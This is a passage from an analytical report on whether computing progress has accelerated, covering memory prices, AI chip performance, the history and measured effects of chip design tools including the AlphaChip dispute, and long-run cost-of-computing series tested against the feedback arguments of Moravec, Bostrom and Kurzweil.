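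Memory prices rose far more. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose by about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge*. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold, though a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory may explain part of that. DRAM prices fell by an average of 30 percent a year from 1974 to 1995. At that rate, reversing a 4.5-fold rise would take more than four years.

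AI accelerators are especially exposed to memory prices because their most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory, a fast, stacked type of DRAM. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the next version in 2027. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in a B300 would cost $6,900 to $12,700. The market researcher TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly.

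TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. High memory prices could lower an index of computing per dollar in those years even if every new chip were better than the last. The index could then jump when the memory shortage ends, without any acceleration in technical progress.

### A narrower task and a larger budget

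The 16-bit performance of the fastest Nvidia chips grew by 69 percent a year, which Del Sozzo and colleagues compare to the growth of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. But the Intel rate is based on SPEC benchmarks, which measure how long complete programs take to run, while the Nvidia rate is based on theoretical peaks at clock rates a chip can sustain only briefly.

A GPU reaches its peak speed only if memory can supply numbers fast enough. Memory bandwidth grew by 23 percent a year across the GPUs in the study, so the number of 16-bit operations a GPU could perform at peak speed per byte delivered from memory grew by 32 percent a year, or almost 17-fold in a decade. Programs that use each number only a few times gained much less than the peak figures suggest. Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents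 grew 4.6-fold in a year, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

General-purpose processors could not make the same gains, because they must run programs that branch unpredictably and often need exact results. Dally cited an ARM processor that spends about 250 picojoules on an instruction, while a 16-bit addition itself uses only 0.03 picojoules. The rest goes to circuitry that makes varied programs run fast, such as by executing instructions out of order. A GPU leaves out much of this circuitry. Nvidia now also gives up speed on scientific work to gain speed on AI, and a rival AMD chip is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 at 64-bit arithmetic.

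Buyers have also accepted larger, hotter and more expensive chips. Among the fastest Nvidia GPUs, launch prices rose by 23 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, and power use rose from 171 to 1,100 watts. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips grew from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, enough to pay for designs that serve a single kind of work. Faster chips met only part of the demand for computation. Dally estimated that training a leading model took 10 million times as much computation in 2024 as in 2012, and attributed a factor of 5,000 to faster GPUs and a factor of 2,000 to using more of them.

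Dally's list of causes includes no design tools, but a design tool helped with at least one of those causes. Nvidia's researchers used MAGNet, a program that generates accelerator circuits, to build a test chip for 4-bit arithmetic in which each small group of numbers has its own scale factor. Nvidia later used the same idea in Blackwell's 4-bit format. MAGNet probably made the idea easier to test, much as simulation did for RISC. The faster growth itself came from lower-precision numbers, matrix instructions and larger chips, and from customers willing to pay for them.

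## Chip design tools: what they did to the work of designing chips

MAGNet belongs to a line of design tools that goes back to the 1970s, when engineers still drew chips on paper. By one estimate, the number of logic gates (small circuits of a few transistors each) a designer could complete in a year rose 300-fold between 1990 and 2011. Chips became more complex at nearly the same rate, so designers needed most of that gain to keep up.

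### From paper to synthesis

**Layout and circuit simulation** tools came first. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the 1970s Intel's draftsmen began using computers to store and check layouts that had become too complicated for paper alone. Engineers still designed the circuits in pencil. They had a version of SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that calculates how the voltages in a circuit change over time. It could handle a few hundred transistors, while Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000.

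Intel tried and failed to simulate the 8086 at a simpler level, as a network of logic gates, but still brought the chip to market. The attempt failed because the designers had saved space with transistor circuits that matched no standard gate, and because the simulator gave too many irrelevant warnings about timing.

**The Mead–Conway method** is a simplified way to design chips, taught in a 1980 textbook by Carver Mead and Lynn Conway. Designers expressed dimensions as multiples of a single unit, so a layout could shrink along with the manufacturing process. They also built chips from regular, repeated blocks. In *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, Conway (2012) called the result a paradigm shift in digital design.

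Intel borrowed the book's approach to timing. All signals had to settle before the next clock phase, so one engineer could check what the circuit computed while another checked that it was fast enough. For the 286 processor, released in 1982, Intel first wrote a register-transfer level (RTL) description, a program that described what each block should do in each clock phase. Engineers then translated it into circuits by hand.

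**Logic synthesis** automates that translation by turning an RTL description into a network of gates. Intel began working with Berkeley researchers on it in 1982, for the control circuits of the 386. A second program, TimberWolf, decided where to place the gates using simulated annealing. It makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also keeps many that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre arrangement. It accepts a change that adds Δ to the cost, for example by lengthening the wires, with probability

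e^(−Δ/T),

where T falls as the program runs. If Δ is 5, the program accepts the change 61 percent of the time when T is 10 but less than 1 percent of the time when T is 1.

Intel ran the layout program TimberWolf for long periods on an IBM mainframe, so computer time replaced drafting work. Its engineers still laid out the data path, where the arithmetic happens, by hand. For the 486, released in 1989, Intel set out to go from a register-transfer-level (RTL) description to finished layout without any hand-drawn circuits. Gelsinger and colleagues wrote that the team of about 100 would have needed to be much larger without these tools. Because they helped build the tools, they are well informed but not neutral.

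Start-ups such as Synopsys began selling synthesis software in the late 1980s, and it spread through the industry in the 1990s.

Checking designs took up a growing share of the work. Until the mid-1980s, Intel found most of the slow paths in a processor only after making the chip. After rival manufacturers of the 286 got their versions to run faster, Intel built a tool to find slow paths earlier. By 2001, engineers who checked designs outnumbered those who created them by two to one on microprocessor teams, according to *Design* (2001), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

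### Do the dates match the changes of pace?

| Tool or method | Main period of adoption | What it replaced | Nearby change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer layout, circuit simulation | 1970s | Paper drawings, hand-cut masks | Components per chip slow down, about 1975 |
| Mead–Conway method | About 1980 | Layout and timing worked out case by case | None |
| Logic synthesis, automatic placement | 1982–89 at Intel, 1990s elsewhere | Hand-drawn control circuits | Processors speed up from 1986 |
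| Reuse of finished blocks, placement by design teams | 1993–99 | New designs for standard parts | Prices fall faster from about 1994 |
| Integrated tool suites, better checking | 2001–05 | Separate programs | Single processors slow down from 2003 |
| AI methods | From 2020 | Manual floor plans and tuning | None (density had slowed by 2014) |

Two of these tool changes happened close to the time of a speed-up, and two close to a slowdown. Logic synthesis matches best. The 386 came out in 1985, a year before the fast period in processor speed began, and the 486 came out in 1989, just before the date Pillai gives for Intel's own acceleration.

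But Intel did not lead the speed-up of the late 1980s. The fastest machines used RISC chips, which were simpler to design. In the 1990s Digital's Alpha chips were among the fastest processors on sale. *Designing High Performance CMOS Microprocessors Using Full Custom Techniques*, by Grundmann, Dobberpuhl and colleagues, describes how Digital developed them by full-custom design, in which engineers shape individual circuits instead of assembling standard ones. Digital's engineers also used software, but the most automated method didn't produce the fastest chips.

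The match with prices in the 1990s is weaker. DRAM prices also began to fall faster around 1995, and better tools for designing logic could not have done much for memory chips.

Transistor counts did not grow faster after synthesis either. In Gelsinger and colleagues' figures for Intel, the count rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 134,000 in 1982, doubling every 1.9 years. It then reached 3.1 million in 1993, doubling every 2.4 years. Over much the same period, the capacity of DRAM chips doubled every 1.5 years. Processors thus fell further behind memory chips in transistor count, when they should have gained on them if synthesis had removed the main obstacle to bigger processors.

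### Sixty years of work to lay out one chip

Two Intel speakers at a conference in January 1979 explained why the industry wanted better tools. In *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?*, Moore (1979) plotted the person-months needed to define, design and lay out a chip, starting with the first planar transistor of 1959. The effort had doubled every two and two-thirds years.

The number of person-months needed to design a chip grew 30 percent a year. Moore added 10 percent a year for the rising cost of each person-month, which made the cost of designing a chip double about every two years. He expected complexity to double at the same rate, so the design cost per component would stay constant. Manufacturing cost per chip hardly depended on complexity, so design would come to account for most of the cost. Moore said that manufacturing technology no longer limited products other than memory, and warned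 that the industry might have to rely on memory chips unless it found better ways to define and design other products.

His figures also imply that designers' productivity grew modestly. If complexity grew by 41 percent a year and effort by 30 percent, the number of components designed per person-month rose by about 9 percent a year.

Moore's colleague Bill Lattin made a more alarming estimate in *VLSI Design Methodology* (Lattin, 1979), that a layout designer completed between five and ten transistors a day, including checking and corrections. The rate was this low even with interactive drawing systems, so the first computer layout tools had not solved the problem. A processor with well over 100,000 transistors, which Lattin expected by 1982, would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug.

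Lattin's remedy was to draw fewer transistors. He divided the total number of transistor positions on a chip by the number that someone had to draw individually:

| Processor | Total (thousands) | Drawn individually (thousands) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8080 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 8085 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 8086 | 29.0 | 6.6 | 4.4 |

The 8086 had more than six times as many transistor positions as the 8080, but designers drew only about 50 percent more of them. Lattin thought a chip could have 10 to 20 positions for each one drawn, which would cut the layout work for the 1982 chip from 60 person-years to five. Repeating a block takes some software, but the saving comes mainly from how engineers organise the chip.

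The 286 arrived on Lattin's schedule, in 1982, with 134,000 transistors, before Intel had used automatic placement and synthesis for most of a processor's control logic. His warning was therefore right about the old method of layout, but the industry could work around the problem without the next generation of tools.

### The design productivity gap

The worry returned in the 1990s as the "design productivity gap". According to the most commonly quoted figures, chip complexity was growing by 58 percent a year and output per designer by only 21 percent. At those rates, teams would have had to grow 14-fold in a decade to make up the difference.

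Early accounts give different numbers for the two rates. William Spencer, who had led SEMATECH, showed a chart from March 1996 with rates of roughly 60 and 20 percent. Spencer and Seitz (1997), in *Engines of Progress*, describe the growing gap as the consensus of a group of design experts. Harry Foster, a specialist at the tool maker Mentor, recalled SEMATECH's warning in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013), where he put the rates at about 40 and 20 percent.

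| Version | Complexity, per year | Designer output, per year | Growth in team size needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually quoted | 58% | 21% | 14-fold |
| Spencer and Seitz | 60% | 20% | 18-fold |
| Foster | 40% | 20% | 5-fold |

The 58 percent figure restates the popular version of Moore's law, in which transistor counts double every 18 months. His slides for Foster in *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?* derive the figure from that assumption. Transistor counts in memory chips grew at that pace, but those in Intel's processors grew by only 33 percent a year from the 286 to the Pentium. At that rate, with designers' output growing by 20 percent a year, a team would have had to grow about threefold in a decade, which is expensive but possible.

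Transistor counts also overstate the design work, because many transistors belong to copies of the same memory cell. The 486 had an 8-kilobyte cache. At the usual six transistors per bit, the cache's cells account for about 390,000 of the chip's 1.2 million transistors.

Foster concluded that the industry never felt the gap. Surveys of design teams support him up to about 2020. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* reported that designs had become larger and took less time, while team sizes stayed roughly flat. It attributed this to better tools and more reuse of finished blocks.

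The problem may have returned since. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster describes a "Productivity Gap 2.0", with fewer chips working on the first manufacturing attempt. He also admits that productivity is hard to measure. A slide in his *Trends in Functional Verification* (Foster, 2017) reports that design productivity had grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985, but it compares the number of engineers with the number of transistors that factories produced. That measure rises when a factory makes more copies of the same chip, even if no new design work has been done.

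### What would a chip cost without the tools?

In 2001 the industry road map estimated that a chip for a handheld computer cost $15 million to design, and that the same chip would have cost $342 million to design without the improvements in design methods made since 1993.

The calculation is simple:

design cost = (gates on the chip ÷ gates per designer per year) × annual cost of a designer and tools.

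The chip had 3 million gates. At the estimated 2001 rate of 91,000 gates per designer per year, it took 33 designer-years. Each designer-year cost about $311,000 in pay and overheads and about $151,000 in software, for a total of about $15 million. At the 1990 rate of 4,000 gates, the chip would have taken 750 designer-years and cost about $346 million, close to the published figure. The estimate therefore only converts the productivity figures into dollars. It also assumes that a company would have designed the same chip by the old methods.

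ITRS's *Design* (2011) made the same calculation for a chip with 48.9 million gates. The hardware cost $25.7 million to design, but would have cost about $7.7 billion at 1990 productivity. The number of gates per designer had risen 300-fold in 21 years, or 31 percent a year, well above the 20 percent a year in the productivity-gap charts.

Software tools account for less than a third of this increase. The road map counts anything that makes design more productive, including ways of organising the work. Grouping its entries by type gives this breakdown:

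| Source of higher output, 1990–2011 | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing finished blocks | 18-fold | 51% |
| Software for placement, synthesis, checking and system modelling | 5-fold | 28% |
| Putting many identical cores on a chip | 2-fold | 12% |
| Engineers who handle a whole block themselves | 1.6-fold | 9% |
| Total | 300-fold | 100% |

A fivefold gain in 21 years is 8 percent a year. The effects of software and reuse can't be cleanly separated, because synthesis makes it easier to move a finished block to a new manufacturing process, so some of the benefit of reuse belongs to software. But reuse also needs companies willing to license their designs and agree on how blocks connect, and using many identical cores is a choice of architecture.

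The figures look more precise than they are. The market researcher Gartner Dataquest estimated them for the road map, and two of the gains, 38.9 percent and 63.6 percent, each appear twice. In 2001 the road map forecast a gain of 37.5 percent in 2003 from an "intelligent testbench" and one of 60 percent in 2005 from designing at a higher level. The 2011 edition lists gains of the same size in the same years as already achieved. It gives the first one a different name and forecasts the intelligent testbench for 2012, again at 37.5 percent. It seems unlikely that anyone had measured the results in between.

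Even the level of output is uncertain. A Japanese working group estimated that designers completed 360,000 new gates a year in 1999, or 720,000 with reuse. Those figures are about 6 and 12 times Gartner Dataquest's estimate for the same year.

### Design became expensive anyway

The cost of designing the most advanced chips rose steeply in the following years. Flamm cites another Gartner study, which put the cost of designing an advanced system chip at under $30 million at 90 nanometres in 2004, $170 million at 32/28 nanometres in 2010 and $270 million at 16/14 nanometres in 2014. The cost thus rose at least ninefold in ten years, or about 25 percent a year.

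These estimates are hard to reconcile with the road map's, which put the design cost of its own 2011 chip at $39.8 million, including $14.1 million for software. The chips are different, and the one in the Gartner study is probably larger and more demanding. Design costs also vary so much from chip to chip that no single figure can represent a whole node.

Design cost did not rise when measured per transistor. According to Intel's 2015 figures, the area of a transistor shrank about 15-fold between the 90- and 14-nanometre nodes. A chip of fixed size could therefore hold about 15 times as many transistors, and the design cost per transistor fell by at most about 40 percent, or about 5 percent a year. This is close to Moore's 1979 forecast that the design cost per component would stay constant.

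Manufacturing cost per transistor fell by about 15 percent a year over the same period, so design took up a growing share of the total cost and sales volume mattered more. A design that costs $270 million adds $2.70 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 100 million, but $270 if it sells one million. A new leading-edge design therefore makes financial sense only for products with very large sales or very high prices.

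Density also fell short. ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) reported that transistor density in finished products had grown only 1.6-fold per node since 2007, although lithography still allowed a doubling. After three nodes at that rate, a product is about half as dense as it could be. ITRS called this a "design capability gap", but many of its causes are physical. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* attributes it to limits on the patterns that lithography can print and to difficulties in making and using the finest wires.

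Design software caused part of the loss, because checking tools used worst-case assumptions about manufacturing variation, which forced engineers to leave wide safety margins. ITRS estimated, optimistically, that better design could recover one node's worth of density between 2013 and 2019. That would be a gain of about 8 percent a year for six years, with no further gain afterward.

### Two readings of a flat trend

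The evidence so far supports two views of what design tools did. The modest view is that they kept design feasible as chips grew, while manufacturing, architecture and markets determined the pace. The stronger view is that growth in complex chips would have stopped without the tools, so they deserve credit for all the growth that followed.

The steady pace of Intel's processor launches doesn't show whether new design tools sped up the work. The 8080, 8086 and 286 came out three, four and four years after the main processor before them. The 386, 486 and Pentium, designed with synthesis and automatic placement, followed at the same intervals. Albert Yu, who ran Intel's microprocessor division, had argued that the new tools were the only way to keep to a two-year rhythm, but none of these launches came that quickly. The tools may have made no difference to the schedule, or they may have kept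 the Pentium, which had 23 times as many transistors as the 286, from taking decades.

Growth in transistor counts doesn't show how much a design tool mattered, because that growth is limited by whichever improves more slowly, manufacturing or design. Suppose manufacturing allows counts to grow by 40 percent a year. If designers could have managed 40 percent with their old methods, growth is 40 percent with or without a new tool. If the old methods would have allowed only 10 percent and the tool raises that to 50, growth is still 40 percent, but it would have been 10 percent without the tool.

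Chip complexity and design tools also influenced each other. Gelsinger and colleagues wrote that Intel developed a new tool whenever a task became too painful to do the old way. Companies that build tools in response to complexity will tend to have just enough design capacity, and the trend will look smooth. Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002) adds that each advance in automation solved one problem and then encouraged more complex chips.

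Only a comparison with designers who lacked a tool could show which of the two views is right, and the record contains a few partial comparisons. Intel finished the 8086 after its gate-level simulator failed, and it finished the 286 before it had automatic layout for most control logic. Digital built its fastest chips by more manual methods. These cases are evidence against the idea that any one tool was indispensable when it arrived.

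The stronger view becomes more convincing as chips get bigger. A design cost of $342 million would not have stopped every product in 2001, since companies were paying almost as much for some chips by 2014. But the 2011 chip, which went into ordinary consumer devices, would have needed over 12,000 designer-years at the 1990 rate. Nobody would have designed it by the old methods. Companies would probably have made a chip with more memory, more repeated blocks and less new logic, as Moore had feared in 1979.

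By the 2000s, design software was almost certainly necessary to make complex logic chips at anything near their actual cost. This is strong support for the tools' effect on the level of progress, but not for the feedback argument, which requires that they raised the growth rate. The breaks in the record give little sign that they did.

### AI methods and the AlphaChip dispute

Since about 2020, companies have begun using machine learning for design work that older tools left to people. The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which plans where the large blocks of a chip should go. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes it. The program places blocks one at a time on a grid and receives a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. It learns to improve its score by trial and error, a method called reinforcement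 learning, and engineers can train it on earlier chips before using it on a new one.

The paper reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who could take months. Google used the method for its own AI chips.

Other researchers disputed the evidence. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt missing parts of the published code and tested it on public designs. They found that simulated annealing, the method Intel had used for the 386, generally did better, and that Google's code started from a rough placement made by a commercial tool, which could affect the result. Igor Markov, who worked for Synopsys, argued in another critique that the method was slower, and worse than human designers and commercial software.

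Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not first trained the program on earlier chips, a step that was central to the method. They also said the critics had used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested the program on chips that used older manufacturing technology. But Google had not released a trained version of the program until 2024, so outsiders could not easily have run the test that the company wanted.

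Neither side's evidence settles the question. Google's results come from private designs that nobody else can check, and the critics' public tests didn't run the full method. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it useful, but it doesn't show that the program beats the best alternatives.

The reported gains are modest. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks of the company's Trillium chip, with wires about 6 percent shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Even if this made the whole chip 6 percent faster, which is unlikely, the gain would equal about two months of progress at Rahman's estimated rate for AI chips, 36 percent a year.

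Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, made a smaller contribution. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit used for multiplying matrices. Google's engineers confirmed that the change was correct and adopted it for a future AI chip. The paper also notes that ordinary synthesis software independently found the same saving later in the design process.

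Nvidia has reported a larger saving on a small part of a chip. Its PrefixRL program used reinforcement learning to design adders that were up to 25 percent smaller than those from a leading commercial tool and just as fast. The H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. It has 80 billion transistors, so even if each of those circuits had 10,000 transistors, together they would contain less than 0.2 percent of the total.

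Savings in time may matter more. Dally said in 2022 that moving Nvidia's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take about ten people most of a year, but a program running on a couple of GPUs could now do most of the work in a few days. The whole schedule shortens by much less, because a chip project still includes architecture, checking and manufacturing.

Tool vendors sell similar methods. In 2020 Synopsys introduced a program that searches for the best settings for its other design tools, and in 2023 it reported that customers had used the program on 100 commercial chips, with power savings of up to 25 percent. In that best case, a chip doing the same work would deliver a third more performance per watt, equal to about ten months of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips. The gain would come only once unless the next version of the program produced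 a similar saving.

Newer systems use language models as assistants or agents that write circuit descriptions, create tests and look for the causes of errors. Nvidia built one called ChipNeMo for its own engineers in 2023, and Synopsys has announced agents for design and checking. Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found a start-up, Ricursive Intelligence. Its business plan follows the feedback argument, using AI to design better chips and then using those chips to train better AI.

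If such systems greatly shorten design, the first sign should be more frequent chip releases. Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release AI chips every year instead of every two years, but a company with its revenue can also do that by running more design teams at once. As for the speed of Nvidia's chips, Dally's breakdown accounts for the whole increase since 2012 without listing design tools, and the measured savings from AI design are too small to stand out against it.

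## Has computing sped itself up? The long-run series and the feedback argument

An acceleration could be too gradual to show up in one product line or one decade. The economist William Nordhaus compiled a record long enough to look for one, from clerks calculating by hand to personal computers. His *The Progress of Computing* (2001) found little progress before about 1940, a sharp break around the Second World War, and average growth of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. Growth varied widely after the break. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) gives his rates as less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80 percent a year after 1980.

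### How to compare a clerk with a computer

A clerk, an adding machine and a personal computer do such different work that no single test suits them all, so Nordhaus linked several measures into a chain. For devices built before about 1944 he mostly relied on the time they took to add. He put them on a common scale with a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8].

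The first bracket estimates how much information an operation handles, with memory and word length (the size of the numbers) in bits. The second is the average time per operation in seconds, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, set the scale so that a person working by hand scores 1. This person adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80, for a weighted average of 16.1 seconds. A five-digit number is about 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus assumed the person had a memory of one digit, or 3.3 bits. The first bracket is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3, or 16.0, and dividing it by 16.1 gives a score of about 1.

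Nordhaus measured the performance of computers from the Second World War to the mid-1970s with a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. Knight had calibrated it on real programs and included the time taken to read in data and deliver results. For later machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, ending with SPEC. The VAX-11/780 scores about 150 million on this scale. Nordhaus calculated the cost of computing by spreading each machine's price over 2,000 hours of use a year, allowing for interest and depreciation, and adding running costs.

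Errors could build up along such a chain, so a colleague checked it by running simple arithmetic on a Dell personal computer, which did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the chained index. The two estimates are close for such a large range, but comparing them tests only the two ends of the chain. The rates for single decades are less certain. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew by 86 percent a year in Nordhaus's series and by 68 percent on a rival benchmark for personal computers.

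The figures before 1945 are the weakest, with estimates for the same machine differing by up to a factor of three. Still, it is hard to doubt that progress was slow before the war. An adding machine made a clerk about six times as fast in a 1909 test by the machine's manufacturer. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four of five contests.

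### Two speed-ups with a slowdown between them

Economists often state growth rates as logarithmic rates, which can cause confusion when growth is this fast. Nordhaus (2002), in a later version of *The Progress of Computing*, warned that a logarithmic rate of 57 percent means growth of 77 percent a year, since e^0.572 is 1.77. This probably explains why some accounts put his growth rate after 1980 at just under 60 percent and others at about 80. His 2001 paper gives rates of 50, 41, 17, 23, 59 and 58 percent for the decades from 1940 onwards. These average out near his overall rate of 55 percent only if they are logarithmic.

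The 2007 version covers 235 machines in its regression and moves the dividing lines by five years:

| Period | Logarithmic rate | Annual growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | about 1% | about 1% | no clear growth |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 24% | 3.2 years |
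| 1985–95 | 74% | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 84% | 1.1 years |

Only the changes in 1945 and 1985 are far too large to be due to chance. The best date for the wartime break is 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

This record fits the feedback argument poorly. The pace of improvement fell in each decade from 1945 to 1985, even though engineers kept getting better computers. Nordhaus could not establish the exact timing or cause of the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. Growth also did not rise again after 1995.

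Some of the swing may come from changes in the sample. In Nordhaus's data, the typical 1980s machine had half the memory of the typical 1970s machine and only twice its computing power, because small, cheap computers were replacing large ones. But a separate analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which AI Impacts summarises, also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s and a later recovery.

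### Faster than exponential?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for acceleration more formally. They took six series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which start in the nineteenth century, and kept only the points that set a new record. They then fitted the curve

y = (1 + c(a + bt))^(1/c),

where y is performance and t is time. As c approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Its growth rate is b × y^(−c), so if c is negative, growth speeds up as performance improves.

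The doubling time then falls linearly to zero. If, for example, c is −0.05 and the doubling time in 1900 is five years, it shortens by about 0.035 years each year, falls to 1.5 years by 2000 and reaches zero in about 2044, when performance would be infinite.

Nagy and colleagues found that c was negative in all six series, by more than chance would explain. This rules out a single constant rate since the nineteenth century, but it doesn't establish a continuing acceleration, because a single step up in the growth rate would also make a long chart bend upwards.

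They tested that possibility by fitting two exponentials joined at a break. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two-part curve did better than the smooth one in five cases out of six, but the differences were too small to decide between them. They were also wary of the two-part curve because allowing one break leaves no reason to rule out more. They warned that curves fitted to past data may not predict the future reliably, and that growth along the smooth curve must break down before it reaches infinity.

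The long-run studies also share data. AI Impacts notes that the computing-speed figures in the Nagy analysis come largely from Moravec, whose data Nordhaus also used in 2001. Nordhaus later found some of Moravec's figures inaccurate when he checked them against original sources, but the wartime break remained after the corrections.

### The argument as Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil made it

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) contains one of the clearest early statements of the feedback argument. Moravec wrote that computing per dollar doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He explained that in the 1980s cheap workstations had replaced the drafting boards of chip and computer designers, and software had taken over more of the design steps. The time needed to bring a new computer generation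 to market had shrunk from two years to less than nine months. He thought his chart hinted at still shorter doubling times to come.

Moravec also gave market reasons for the speed-up. The industry had become larger and more competitive, and companies that failed to keep up lost business. He offered no way to separate the effect of these changes from that of the workstations.

His two-year doubling time for the post-war decades is an average over 1940 to 1980, when computing per dollar rose a millionfold. Nordhaus's rates show the doubling time getting longer over most of that period, which a single average can't reveal.

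The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar history in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He wrote that the doubling time for processor speed had fallen from two years to 18 months, and that the latest data pointed to "a doubling time as short as twelve months". But his claim about feedback was more limited. He expected a self-reinforcing loop to begin once AI reached human level, because AI systems would then help to build better ones. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012.

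The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the argument into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the computing speed that a given sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He started from two assumptions, that computers improve in proportion to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed:

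V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V.

Putting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

This is ordinary exponential growth. If c₁c₂ is 0.35, knowledge doubles every two years indefinitely. Kurzweil's first model includes the whole feedback loop, but its growth rate is constant.

The acceleration comes from a third assumption. The resources that society devotes to computing, N, also grow exponentially, and they multiply the rate at which knowledge accumulates:

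N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W.

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)).

Suppose knowledge starts out doubling every two years and resources grow by 7 percent a year. After ten years the growth rate has doubled, so knowledge doubles every year. After twenty years it doubles every six months.

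Kurzweil also considered stronger feedback, in which knowledge W grows as dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1. W then becomes infinite at a finite date, which is time 1 if a is 2 and W starts at 1. He rejected this version because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data fitted a double exponential.

All of these equations assume that a given percentage improvement never becomes harder, so the next one takes no more knowledge or computing than the last. Kurzweil considered his assumptions conservative because independent inventions, such as pipelining and a better way of wiring chips, multiply each other's benefits.

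### What happened to the doubling times

Kurzweil fitted his own curve to twentieth-century data, which makes his claim easy to test. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

The curve has a doubling time of about 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. It implies that computing per dollar rose 60-fold between 2011 and 2017. AI Impacts estimated that, over about the same years, the cheapest hardware was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years. That is 15 to 26 percent a year, or a 2.4- to 4-fold rise in six years.

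The AI Impacts estimate uses 32-bit arithmetic, so it misses the gains that AI chips made with smaller number formats. Those gains are too small to make the data fit the curve. In Epoch AI's longer-run estimate for AI chips, performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which is about a fivefold rise in six years.

Bostrom's twelve-month doubling time lasted longer by the measure he followed, the speed of the fastest supercomputer. That speed rose from 1.5 trillion operations a second in December 1997 to 260 trillion in October 2005, doubling every 12.6 months. But the 2005 machine, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 processors, and Bostrom noted that the gains in this line of machines came from using more processors, not dramatically faster ones. Single-processor speed was already growing much more slowly by then. He had also suggested restating Moore's law in terms of computing per dollar,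 and by that measure the twelve-month doubling ended.

Moravec's hardware forecast held up better than his hint that progress was accelerating. He expected machines capable of 100 trillion instructions a second to be cheap in the 2020s. Reaching that speed from the 500 million instructions a second that he said AI programs had available in 1998 takes about 17.6 doublings. At a steady 18 months each, those doublings would finish in 2024, so his forecast did not require doubling times to shorten.

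Moravec and Bostrom wrote in the late 1990s, when chip prices were halving about every eight months, so a trend drawn through those years was bound to look like an acceleration.

### Eighteen times the research effort

Bostrom thought progress might slow if funding levelled off, because the industry had for years been using more engineers per chip and spending more on research and development. A new chip took about 400 engineers, and research and development spending was $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

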